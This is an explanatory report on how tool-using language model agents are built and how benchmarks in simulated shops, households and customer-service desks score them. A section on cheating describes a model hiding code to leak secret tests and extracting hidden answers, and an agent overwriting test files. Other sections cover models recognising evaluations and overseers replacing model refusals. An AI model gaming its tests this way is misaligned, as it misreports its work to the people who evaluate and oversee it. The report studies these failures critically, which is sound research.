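# Whether tool-using language model agents show reliable goal-directed behaviour in simulated environments

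## How a language model is made into an agent that uses tools

A language model agent is a computer program in which a language model works on a task by taking a series of actions through other software. Someone gives it an instruction, such as to buy a lamp for less than forty dollars, and the program runs with little or no further guidance until the model declares the task done or some limit stops it. Researchers test many such agents in simulated environments, such as imitation web shops, households described in text, mock offices and customer-service desks. Each environment has its own state, which the researchers can reset after every attempt. Researchers disagree about what the tests establish. An agent that buys the right lamp may have pursued a goal, or it may have followed a familiar pattern that happened to lead to the right lamp, and it may fail the next time it attempts the same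 purchase. Judging such cases requires knowing what each part of the system did.

### The model and the loop around it

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The input text is called the prompt, and the context window is the most text the model can take in at once. The network keeps no record between runs, so anything that should influence its output must be in the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, a company announcement from March 2023, notes that models by themselves can only "emit text" and that another process must carry out any instructions in the text.

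A scaffold is an ordinary program that stands between the model and everything else. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, describes four agents built on the same plan from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The scaffold first sends the model a prompt containing the goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and the types of action available. The model can then write a "thought", a passage of reasoning about what to do next, followed by an action. The scaffold picks out the command from this text and runs it on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The command might be a line of code, a step in a text-based browser or the delegation of a subtask. The scaffold adds the thought, the action and the result to the prompt and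 calls the model again. The run ends when the agent returns an answer or meets a stopping condition, such as getting stuck repeating itself.

Since the prompt grows with every round, a long run can overflow the context window. METR's simplest scaffold dropped the earliest actions to make room, and saved long outputs to a file instead of pasting them into the prompt. The other scaffolds also let the model hand a subtask to a new subagent with an empty context, and passed messages between the two. Whoever writes the scaffold therefore partly decides how much of the run stays available to the model. Human overseers also reviewed many of the actions that had side effects. When a model refused a task, they replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the generation continue from there. They did this because METR wanted to measure what the agents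 could do, and a refusal would have hidden it.

In an invented example of the division of labour, a user asks an AI office assistant to book a half-hour meeting with Helen Marsh on Thursday afternoon. The scaffold's prompt lists three API calls, which are requests that one program makes to another through a fixed interface.

| Round | Model writes | Scaffold does | Tool returns | Environment afterwards |
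|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thought: her directory entry is needed first. Action: find_contact("Helen Marsh") | Parses the action, calls the directory, appends the result | Contact 4417 | Unchanged |
| 2 | Thought: check when she is free. Action: read_calendar(4417, "Thursday") | Parses, calls the calendar, appends the result | Busy 12:00 to 15:00, free afterwards | Unchanged |
| 3 | Thought: 15:00 fits the request. Action: book_meeting(4417, "Thursday 15:00", 30) | Parses, calls the calendar, appends the result | "Booked" | A new entry at 15:00 |
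| 4 | Action: finish("The meeting is booked for 15:00.") | Shows the sentence to the user and ends the run | Nothing | Unchanged |

The model contributed only four short texts. The tools are the interfaces to the directory and the calendar. The environment is the data stored behind them, which only the third call changed. The model could have written the same closing sentence even if the calendar had no entry. A run can also fail through no fault of the model. If the scaffold misreads a bracket or the calendar returns last week's data, the meeting goes wrong whatever the model wrote. METR encountered this kind of problem when its browsing tool listed page elements outside the visible window, and an overseer had to scroll the page by hand before the model's typing command would work.

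### How models came to write tool calls

The loop works only if the model writes commands that a parser can read, and ordinary text prediction doesn't guarantee that it will. The systems from 2021 to 2023 differ mainly in how they get the model to write such commands.

In *WebGPT*, published in December 2021, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser with about ten commands, including ones to search, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage and stop. They reasoned that a model trained only on natural language would not know the format of a valid command, so they collected about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with the same browser and trained the model to imitate them. WebGPT already had most of the loop that later agents use. At each step the model received a written summary of the current state and replied with a command. Browsing continued until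 the model issued a command to end it or reached a limit on the number of actions or the length of the quotations. Invalid commands did nothing but still counted towards the action limit.

In May 2022, the company AI21 Labs described MRKL, a system in which a separate router sends each input to the most suitable module, such as a calculator or a database, or to a general language model if no other module fits (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, *MRKL Systems*, 2022). The hard part is to work out the exact inputs for a tool from loose wording, for example by turning "I lost one ball" into a subtraction. Karpas and colleagues trained a model on sums with one-digit numbers and got perfect accuracy on additions of up to nine digits, because the calculator did the arithmetic. GPT-3, without a calculator, had correctly answered about a quarter of four-digit sums. MRKL could pass one module's output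 to another, but its design had no running record of thoughts and results from which a model chose its next step.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), published in October by researchers at Princeton and Google, got a language model to use tools without further training. It put a few worked examples in the prompt of Google's PaLM, six for one set of questions and three for another. A human annotator wrote each example as a repeating sequence of thought, action and observation, and the model continued the pattern on a new question. For questions about facts, the model could take three actions. *Search* returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, *lookup* found the next sentence that contained a given string, and *finish* gave the answer.

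Yao and colleagues also stated the idea formally. At step *t*, an agent has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the sequence of observations and actions so far, and a policy π(aₜ | cₜ) that gives the probability of each next action. ReAct expands the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An element âₜ of L is a thought. A thought does not change the environment or return an observation. It is only added to the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), and in this formulation it matters only because it makes some actions more probable.

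Researchers disagree about whether thoughts make better actions more probable. When Yao and colleagues removed the thoughts from their examples but kept the actions, success rates fell in a simulated household and a simulated shop. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) re-examined the household and attributed the performance instead to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task. Trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, affected the results. If that is right, a written plan in a ReAct transcript may be copied from a near-identical example, so it is weak evidence that the model worked anything out.

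*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), released by Meta that February, returned to training but did without most of the human demonstrations. The researchers had a model insert possible API calls into a large body of ordinary text, then ran the calls. They kept a call if including it with its result lowered the model's error in predicting the text that followed by at least a chosen threshold. The baseline was the lower of two errors, one with no call and one with the call but not its result. They then trained the model on the text with these calls included. In use, the model writes a marker when a result is due, and the software pauses generation, runs the call, inserts the result and resumes generation. The researchers allowed only one call per input, to stop the model from calling tools endlessly without answering, so Toolformer used tools but was not an agent in the sense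 of METR's loop.

ChatGPT plugins brought tool calls to ordinary users. OpenAI began to release them on 23 March 2023, and Engadget's *ChatGPT's new plugins will deliver real-time stats* quotes the company's description of the model as an "intelligent API caller". To offer a plugin, a developer needed an API, its specification in a standard format, and a short manifest file with one description for people and another for the model. When a user switched the plugin on, ChatGPT placed its documentation in the prompt so that the model could write calls to it. Developers could connect a program quickly this way. The day after the launch, Willison (2023) reported in *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data* that he had connected ChatGPT to Datasette, his program for publishing databases. He already knew that the GPT models could write database queries, and Datasette already had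 an API to run them.

Companies such as Expedia, Instacart and Wolfram made the first third-party plugins. OpenAI added a web browser that could fetch pages but not submit forms, and a Python interpreter without internet access. It has since withdrawn plugins as a product, but developers still describe tools to models in the prompt.

### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

With plugins, a person still typed each request. Two hobbyist programs from spring 2023 removed that need. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) describes their origins. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the small company Significant Gravitas, uploaded Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023. At about the same time, Yohei Nakajima, a Seattle venture capitalist who was not a professional software developer, wrote the prototype that a friend named BabyAGI. He had seen people use ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for business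 ideas and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the company alone.

According to its own description, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* chains together the model's "thoughts" to achieve "whatever goal you set". The chaining relies on one long prompt, which users soon copied out in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, and *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), a page on a personal blog. Under the prompt's instructions, the model must reply only in JSON, a format of labelled fields that other programs can read. The first fields hold the thought itself, the reasoning behind it, a plan as a short bulleted list, "constructive self-criticism", and a summary to say to the user. The command's name and arguments follow. The prompt also includes an instruction to criticise its own "big-picture behavior" constantly and a warning that every command has a cost.

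Auto-GPT's memory is stored outside the model. Kahn describes how such programs used Pinecone, a database that can store a model's earlier responses and retrieve them later. In the blog's copy of the prompt, the date and time are followed by the line "This reminds you of these events from your past:" and a space for whatever the database has returned. The scaffold looks up the old text and pastes it into the prompt, without the model recalling anything.

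The code for the loop is short. LangChain, an open-source library for linking prompts together, published its own version. On each pass, the program sends the model the goals, the message history, the memory and a fixed instruction to determine the next command. It parses the reply, then returns the final answer if the command is to finish, or otherwise finds the tool with the matching name. An optional cap limits the number of passes. The history records the fixed instruction as a message from a human, although the program supplies it at every step.

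In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) adapted the design to a simulated shop and a simulated household by entering the task as the goal and presenting each possible action as a tool. Results were poor when the prompt only described the tools, and improved considerably when it included one to three worked examples. Vicuna, one of the four models they tried, completed no tasks because it could not produce output in the required format.

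In BabyAGI, by contrast, the program keeps the plan as a task list and uses three separate prompts to carry out and update it. The program takes the first task off the list and sends it to the model with the overall objective and relevant earlier results, then stores the reply in a database. In a second prompt, it gives the model the objective, that result and the remaining tasks, and asks for new tasks. In a third, it asks the model to put the whole list in a better order, and the cycle restarts. For example, if the objective is to organise a street party and the first task is to list what the party needs, the model's reply might mention a road closure. The model might then respond to the second prompt by adding "find out how to apply for a permit", and to the third by moving that task to the top.

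Nakajima's original program looped without end. The version documented in LangChain's *BabyAGI* stops when the task list is empty or after a set number of rounds. According to the same page, the program can draw up a list of tasks without tools, but carrying them out produces nothing concrete. Nakajima's first version had this limitation too. According to Kahn, it did not act on its responses, and other developers added that part. An early BabyAGI could therefore spend hours planning the street party and revising the plan without sending the council a message.

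Both programs restate the goal to the model on every pass. If such an agent is still working on its first objective after fifty rounds, it has been reminded of that objective fifty times, so its persistence is due at least as much to the scaffold as to the model.

### From prompting to training

The agent loop used in 2026 is still recognisably the one used in 2022. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on 3D printing, presents ReAct's cycle of thought, tool call and observation as a general paradigm. The prompt also still serves as working memory. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance*, developer documentation that covers GPT-6.2, warns that a model that loses access to its earlier reasoning may give worse answers and use tokens repeating work.

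Auto-GPT had to explain its format to a general-purpose model in every prompt, with no guarantee that the model would follow it. By 2025 and 2026, AI laboratories were instead training their models in tool use through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, making tool calls as it goes, and each outcome is scored. The training then adjusts the network so that the choices that led to high scores become more probable, which means nobody has to write out the correct sequence of commands.

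OpenAI had tried reinforcement learning with WebGPT, and the gains were small. Nakano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of answers, trained a second model to predict their preferences, and used its score at the end of each browsing session as the reward. People preferred the resulting answers to those from a model trained only on demonstrations 58% of the time. A simpler method, generating 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest score, won 68% of such comparisons. Adding reinforcement learning to this method helped so little that the team left it out of its main models.

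ReAct gave a stronger hint that training would help. When Yao and colleagues only prompted the smaller versions of PaLM, the ReAct format did worst of the four they compared on one set of questions. After further training on 3,000 successful transcripts, it did best, and a trained model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) beat a 62-billion-parameter model prompted in any of the four formats. They suggested reinforcement learning as a way to improve the results further. In 2023, METR's researchers also expected that more training of existing models could produce much more competent agents, even if that training had another purpose.

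Training models to use tools changes how test results should be interpreted. When a model run through Auto-GPT failed, the reason could be that it had never learned to work in a loop, as was the case with Vicuna. That explanation rarely applies to a model that has practised with tools during training. Such a model's successes also need closer scrutiny, because its training rewarded high scores on tasks of this general kind.

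## What a success in a simulated environment shows

A simulated environment needs a state, tools, an instruction and a success test, which checks after the run whether the agent completed the task. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of such tasks, and publish success rates, the shares of runs that passed the test. The conclusions a success supports therefore depend on what the test checked.

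### How six environments decide success

ReAct tests its method in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. ALFWorld describes rooms and objects in text. An agent told to put a clean mug on a desk types short commands to find, wash and place one, and it succeeds once a clean mug is on the desk. WebShop uses product listings taken from Amazon. The run ends when the agent buys something, and a formula scores the purchase between 0 and 1 by how well it matches the attributes, options and price in the instruction. A lamp of the right kind in the wrong colour earns a partial score, but only a full match counts as a success.

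WebArena gives the agent a browser and working replicas of websites. In some tasks the agent must find a fact and in others it must change a site, so the benchmark needs several tests of success. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), an audit of ten benchmarks, lists four: an exact match with a stored answer, a search for the stored answer inside the reply, a second language model acting as judge, and a comparison of the site's final state with the correct one.

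AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Spotify and the payment service Venmo. The agent writes code that operates them through 457 APIs. According to *ProST* (2025), which used AppWorld in research on training small models, 101 database tables hold the app data of about 100 invented people. Each of the 750 tasks comes with unit tests, short programs that each check one condition. The tests examine which records changed during the run, so they can catch unwanted side effects as well as missing work.

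*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) adds a simulated customer to the environment. The agent works for a retailer or an airline, with database tools and a written policy to follow, and GPT-4 plays the customer from an instruction that the agent never sees. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The reward is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one and the agent's messages contain every piece of information that the task calls for, and 0 otherwise. This scoring works only if each task has exactly one right outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran a GPT-4 agent on draft tasks and reworded the customer's instructions until they found no more ambiguities. In a successor, *τ²-bench*, the customer can also act on the shared environment.

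ToolEmu uses a language model to simulate tools. When the agent makes a call, the model generates a reply that the tool might have given. Researchers can therefore test an agent with tools that nobody has built, which suits ToolEmu's purpose of finding risky behaviour. But there is no database to compare at the end, so another language model grades the transcript, and the grade's reliability depends on that model's judgement.

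### One refund, four runs

In one τ-bench task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she has to choose, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle and refund her credit card. The table shows how the test would score four invented runs. In all four, the agent tells her both amounts.

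| What the agent does | Database at the end | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the choice, gets her agreement and returns the bottle | Return requested; nothing else changed | 1 |
| Exchanges the pet bed and the chair | Exchange requested; no return | 0 |
| Returns the bottle and also overwrites her home address | Return requested; address wrong | 0 |
| Returns the bottle without asking her to confirm | Same as in the first run | 1 |

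The third agent does what Davis asked but fails, because the test compares the whole database with the expected one. The fourth passes even though it skips the customer confirmation that the shop's policy requires. Yao and colleagues mention this case and describe a full reward as perhaps necessary but not sufficient for a successful run.

A test of the final database also cannot detect actions that only read it. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, compared τ-bench runs with successful reference runs. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing action that changed the database was associated with 96% lower odds of success, compared with 19% lower odds for each extra or missing action that only read it. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, because an unnecessary search doesn't change the database.

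AppWorld's unit tests check a list of conditions, so they miss any unwanted change that no condition covers. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, took correct runs, planted an error in each, confirmed the damage independently and then ran the official tests. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work but passed some with extra actions. One task asks the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who have not paid for their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests, but a run that sends the last one twice also passes, because the tests match requests to people without counting them. Abrich found that such duplicates passed in six of 48 tasks. In WorkArena, a set of browser tasks in business software, he filled in a form field that the task had not asked for. When the test ran only once, after the agent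 had submitted the form, it passed all 36 of these runs.

He designed these errors after reading the tests' code, so the counts do not indicate how often agents exploit the gaps. Agents do make errors of this kind, though. In AppWorld's baseline results, 29 failed runs sent the same payment request twice. One of the real agent runs that Abrich re-examined passed even though it had started playing music when the task was only to queue some songs. Three published training methods take their rewards from AppWorld's tests and would give the duplicate request full reward, so training would not discourage it.

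*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes a stricter test, which compares the database before and after each trial, including user privileges and settings, and counts any change outside the task as damage. The experimenters first planted known damage to check that the comparison would find it, and they never accepted the agent's own report as evidence.

### Passing without pursuing the goal

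Zhu and colleagues set out two conditions for inferring an ability from a benchmark score. Outcome validity means that the test gives a positive result if and only if the agent has completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Of the ten benchmarks they audited, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity.

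Their most striking example is an agent that does nothing. Some τ-bench customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. A program that returns only empty replies therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, slightly more than the 35% that Yao and colleagues had reported for an agent running on GPT-4o. (In retail, only 6% of tasks are of this kind.) An agent that looks up the ticket, reads the rule and explains the refusal gets the same reward as a program that never calls a model. The problem also affects the later τ²-bench, where *Veritas* (2026), a study of how to build better tests, identifies 24 airline tasks on which the test cannot distinguish a correct run from doing nothing.

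An agent can succeed at a task without using everything it was told, which makes its success harder to interpret. Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from GPT-4o's prompt and ran the tasks again. Retail success fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that most of the earlier successes came from common-sense use of the tools and depended little on the shop's rules. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, success fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. That is far below the score of an agent that does nothing, presumably because an agent that doesn't know the rules grants requests it should refuse. Testing whether success falls when part of the instruction is removed gives better evidence of what the agent was responding to than the original score does.

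Other loopholes let an agent pass without doing the task. A few τ-bench tasks only check whether a certain string appears in the agent's messages, so an agent that outputs the entire database passes them. For WebArena tasks whose correct answer is "N/A", the judging model accepts an empty reply. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, the agent could overwrite the test files with a check that always succeeds and score 100% without solving any of the tasks.

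Tests also fail agents that did the right thing. Cuadron and colleagues found so many mistakes in τ-bench's answer keys that even a faultless agent could score no more than roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. They also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions too vague. For example, one customer wants to pay "with the credit card" but has several on file, so an agent that picks a reasonable card may still produce a database that doesn't match the answer key. These findings suggest that a run can succeed without earning a full reward. Cuadron and colleagues also say the errors persist in τ²-bench. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench run in which a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other two cost. The agent correctly answered $708 but failed because the total in the answer key,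 $1,628, included the cancelled flights.

Such errors are common elsewhere. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports defects in about a third of the tasks (28) in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. In more than half of these, the test's requirements differed from those in the instruction. One test required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, which was not in the instruction.

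Several groups have tried to repair the airline tasks. Cuadron and colleagues released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, and Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page of agent results, takes its main scores from a cleaned subset. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes another approach, in which language models read the transcript of each failed run, the policy and the answer key, then judge whether the agent or the benchmark caused the failure. Scores from 2024 are not comparable with scores from a cleaned version, even if both are called τ-bench.

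### Simulated and human customers

Even with a perfect answer key, success on τ-bench would depend on the customer, which is played by a language model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 tasks and compared the results with those from 31 simulated customers, using the same GPT-5.2 agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with some.

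The transcripts suggest why. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns and were polite in 15%, compared with 1% and 49% for GPT-4o. Simulated customers tended to volunteer order numbers and email addresses at the start, and when something went wrong they suggested another approach where a person might complain. The agent therefore had to ask for less information and handle fewer complaints. Four models trained specifically to imitate users produced lower success rates than people did, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to poor role-playing rather than greater realism.

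Participants also judged whether the agent had succeeded, and they often disagreed with the automatic test. They called 70.6% of the runs with a reward of 0 successful, and 33% of the runs with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the faulty answer keys. Participants can also misjudge a run, since someone who gets a refund that the policy forbids may well report a success. They were also only playing the part of customers, and most were English speakers in the United States.

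For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the retail tasks. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Success rates in simulation were too high on moderately difficult tasks and too low on hard ones, so subtracting a constant would not correct the error. The simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports a very small experiment by PayPal staff in which the pass rate on a single task moved between 50% and 100% when the customer's personality was varied.

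A simulated customer can also make mistakes that change the task. *UserProxyBench* (2026) lists three: giving away information too early, inventing facts about the environment and ending the conversation too soon. In each case, the agent may receive the same reward even though it never faced the intended problem.

### Scoring an agent that cheats

The benchmark flaws described so far helped or hurt agents by accident, but a capable agent may also look for flaws to exploit. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR defines cheating as improving one's result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the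 expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same scaffold.

METR summarises such evaluations as a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol the figure depends almost entirely on how one scores the cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
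|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting the cheating runs as failures measures how often the model did the work within the rules, and may understate what it could have done without cheating. Counting them as successes measures how well it can obtain a passing result by any means. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which led to an upper limit equal to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it believes the model is not significantly more capable than its best competitors. OpenAI had the right to approve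 the report before publication, although METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

In these runs, a pass is especially weak evidence that the agent pursued the goal. The do-nothing agent passes without any organised behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits took planning and served a goal in the everyday sense, but that goal was a good test result, and the person who set the task wanted working software. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate is not a fixed property of the model.

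### What a simulation leaves out

Designers simplify simulated environments on purpose. Yao and colleagues started from the simplest database designs they could devise for τ-bench, and rules such as one return per order exist partly to keep the tasks easy to score. Another benchmark, *SABER* (2026), which tests the safety of coding agents and is unrelated to the Amazon study, uses imitation network services so that no data can leak. Its designers acknowledge that their sandbox lacks much of what a real company has, such as services that run for months, permissions shared among many users and centrally enforced security rules. Passing the benchmark therefore doesn't show how an agent would handle these. Mistakes in a simulation also have no lasting consequences, because the researchers reset the environment and start again.

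Live websites make a benchmark more realistic, but a correct solution can stop working when the sites change. OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use, uses live websites for some tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, which lowered one agent's measured success there by 28 percentage points. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, 43% of the defective tasks depended on outside software or web content that had changed since the benchmark's release. Frozen copies of websites give repeatable results, but they may no longer match the current sites.

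A simulation also differs from ordinary use because the model may recognise it as a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. In every model, a probe could distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use. Given one of each, it ranked the pair correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the information is present in the network, but not that it affects what the model does.

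Models' unprompted remarks are a poor guide to whether they have noticed that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of evaluations as tests, and its successor, Opus 4.6, recognised 45.5%. But the rate at which the models mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A researcher who only searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

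*SayDo* (2026) examined models that control simulated robots in hazardous situations. Among episodes with visible reasoning, the model appeared to suspect a test in 19% of those with a single exchange, but in only 6% of those in which it steered the robot step by step. Models rarely remarked that the world was simulated, although the camera images were not photorealistic. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of the suspicion. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it showed suspicion and 39% of those in which it did not. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, or the most obviously dangerous scenes may also have looked most like tests. Suspicion did not always help. In one episode, the model reasoned that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

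Most of this research concerns safety, where a model has a clear reason to behave better when observed. It provides much less evidence about whether an agent handles an ordinary task, such as Mei Davis's refund, any differently when it suspects it is being tested.

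## How often agents have succeeded in simulated environments

### The first scores in the shop and the household

The first agents in WebShop, a simulated shop stocked with Amazon's listings, did about half as well as people. In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a model on recordings of human shopping sessions, and it made a fully correct purchase in 29% of its runs, compared with 59% for skilled human shoppers and about 10% for a simple rule-based program. Since even skilled shoppers failed about four times in ten, part of the difficulty probably lies in vague instructions or a strict success test, so it is unreasonable to expect an agent to come near 100%.

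In October 2022, ReAct outperformed a trained model on WebShop without any further training, succeeding on 40% of 500 instructions with one worked example in the prompt. In the simulated household ALFWorld, it completed 71% of 134 games, compared with 37% for an agent trained on expert demonstrations. The 71% was the best of six results, each from a different choice of worked examples, and the average was 57%.

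### Auto-GPT against small trained models

ReAct gave the model worked examples of whole tasks. In spring 2023, Auto-GPT was promoted as needing only a goal and a list of tools. Yang and colleagues tested this claim in June with four models, using the first 50 WebShop instructions and 134 ALFWorld games, the same number used to test ReAct. They kept the WebShop test short because GPT-4 was expensive to run.

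The comparison agents were small models trained to imitate successful behaviour. In the simulated shop, one network wrote the search query and another chose among the products, pages and options. In the simulated household, a text-only agent had learned from expert demonstrations. In the table of main results, "Bought something" is the share of shopping runs that ended in any purchase, right or wrong.

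| Agent | WebShop: success | WebShop: bought something | ALFWorld: success | ALFWorld: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 24% | 68% | 48.5% | 58.2% |
| Auto-GPT with Claude | 14% | 96% | 8.2% | 79.1% |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 86% | 7.5% | 86.6% |
| Auto-GPT with Vicuna | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation-trained model | 22.7% | 100% | 30.6% | See below |
| Rule: buy the first search result | 6% | 100% | Not run | Not run |

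In the shop, GPT-4's lead over the trained model was less than one purchase in 50. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval around GPT-4's 24% success rate is about 14% to 37%, so the test does not show which was better. The household result is firmer, as GPT-4 won 65 games and the trained model won 41. GPT-4, running in Auto-GPT, was also allowed fewer steps than the trained models, with 20 against 100 in the shop and 35 against 50 in the household.

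GPT-4 bought something in only about two thirds of its shopping runs, but when it did buy, it was right 35% of the time, compared with 23% for the trained model. Yang and colleagues point out that a real customer might prefer no purchase to a wrong one. That is reasonable, but an agent that runs out of steps also buys nothing, so not every run without a purchase reflects a decision not to buy.

The last column of the table needs more care, because the paper never defines completion. It does say that when the imitation-trained agent left a game incomplete, it had typically used up its steps. If the same holds for the language models, a completed game is one that the agent itself brought to an end, whether or not it had done the task. GPT-3.5 then ended about 116 of its 134 games and had succeeded in ten of them. GPT-4 ended about 78 and had succeeded in 65. (The comparison doesn't apply to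 the imitation-trained agent, whose games ended when the simulator registered success.)

These figures are slightly inconsistent. The paper also gives the share of completed games that were correct, and for GPT-4 that share, 62.8%, would imply about 103 completed games. The discrepancy hardly matters for GPT-3.5, because more than nine in ten of its completed games were incorrect on either calculation. A user who relied only on the agents' reports that they had finished would have thought GPT-3.5 the most successful of the four models.

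Auto-GPT may have done badly because an instruction such as "heat the mug and put the mug on the countertop" assumes that the agent knows how to heat things in this particular world. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude struggled to work this out, and suspected that examples of complete games would have helped. ReAct's result supports this. Its prompts contained such examples, and PaLM, an older model than GPT-4, won more games with them than GPT-4 did in Auto-GPT.

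In a further experiment, the program added a next command suggested by the imitation-trained model and told the language model to use its own judgement. In the shop, GPT-4's success rose from 24% to 30% with one suggestion and to 32% with five. In the household, the suggestions were poor because the trained model often got stuck repeating one move. GPT-4 mostly did not follow them and improved slightly, to 51.5%, while GPT-3.5 fell from 7.5% to 3%. In one game, GPT-3.5 had already looked at a shelf when the trained model suggested going to it. GPT-3.5 followed the suggestion, writing that it "should have been more thorough" the first time.

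Yang and colleagues concluded that Auto-GPT had proved its potential for practical use. The household result gives this some support, but the shop result gives it very little. Auto-GPT made the wrong purchase or none at all in three out of four shopping tasks, while skilled people got more than half right on the same site.

### METR's pilot and the larger benchmarks of 2023

METR's pilot study from the same year used harder and more varied tasks. Kinniment and colleagues ran each of four agents once on each of 12 tasks. The agents worked on a virtual machine but also used real websites and online services, so the setting was only partly simulated. A human overseer graded all 48 runs against written criteria.

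Of the 48 runs, nine completed the task, three completed part of it and 36 failed. All four agents found a password in a file system. Two placed a phone call through an online service, two found a vote count on Wikipedia, and one listed the most-read articles on the BBC's website. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a usable Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a picture and installing a language model on a rented server. METR had chosen tasks that ranged from easy to far beyond what agents could do at the time, and it did not compare the agents with humans. The nine successes therefore show how far up that range the agents got, but the 19% success rate does not estimate how often they would succeed at any ordinary kind of work.

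Even in the failed runs, the agents proposed plausible plans, wrote suitable code and navigated websites. They also corrected some of their mistakes, especially when the error message was clear. They failed when a problem required a different approach. One agent, looking for the number of valid votes in Austria's 2022 presidential election, did not scroll far enough down the page and decided to wait until the results were out. When the same agent had to count dogs, it set out to train its own image recogniser and invented a dataset for it.

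Another agent had to make sure that its scaffold would restart after a crash. It scheduled a restart script, guessed the scaffold's location without checking, and then tested the script by trying to kill the running scaffold. METR had put only an imitation scaffold on that machine, but killing a real one would have ended the agent's own run. Each command made sense as the next step in a familiar procedure, but the agent had not taken account of its own situation.

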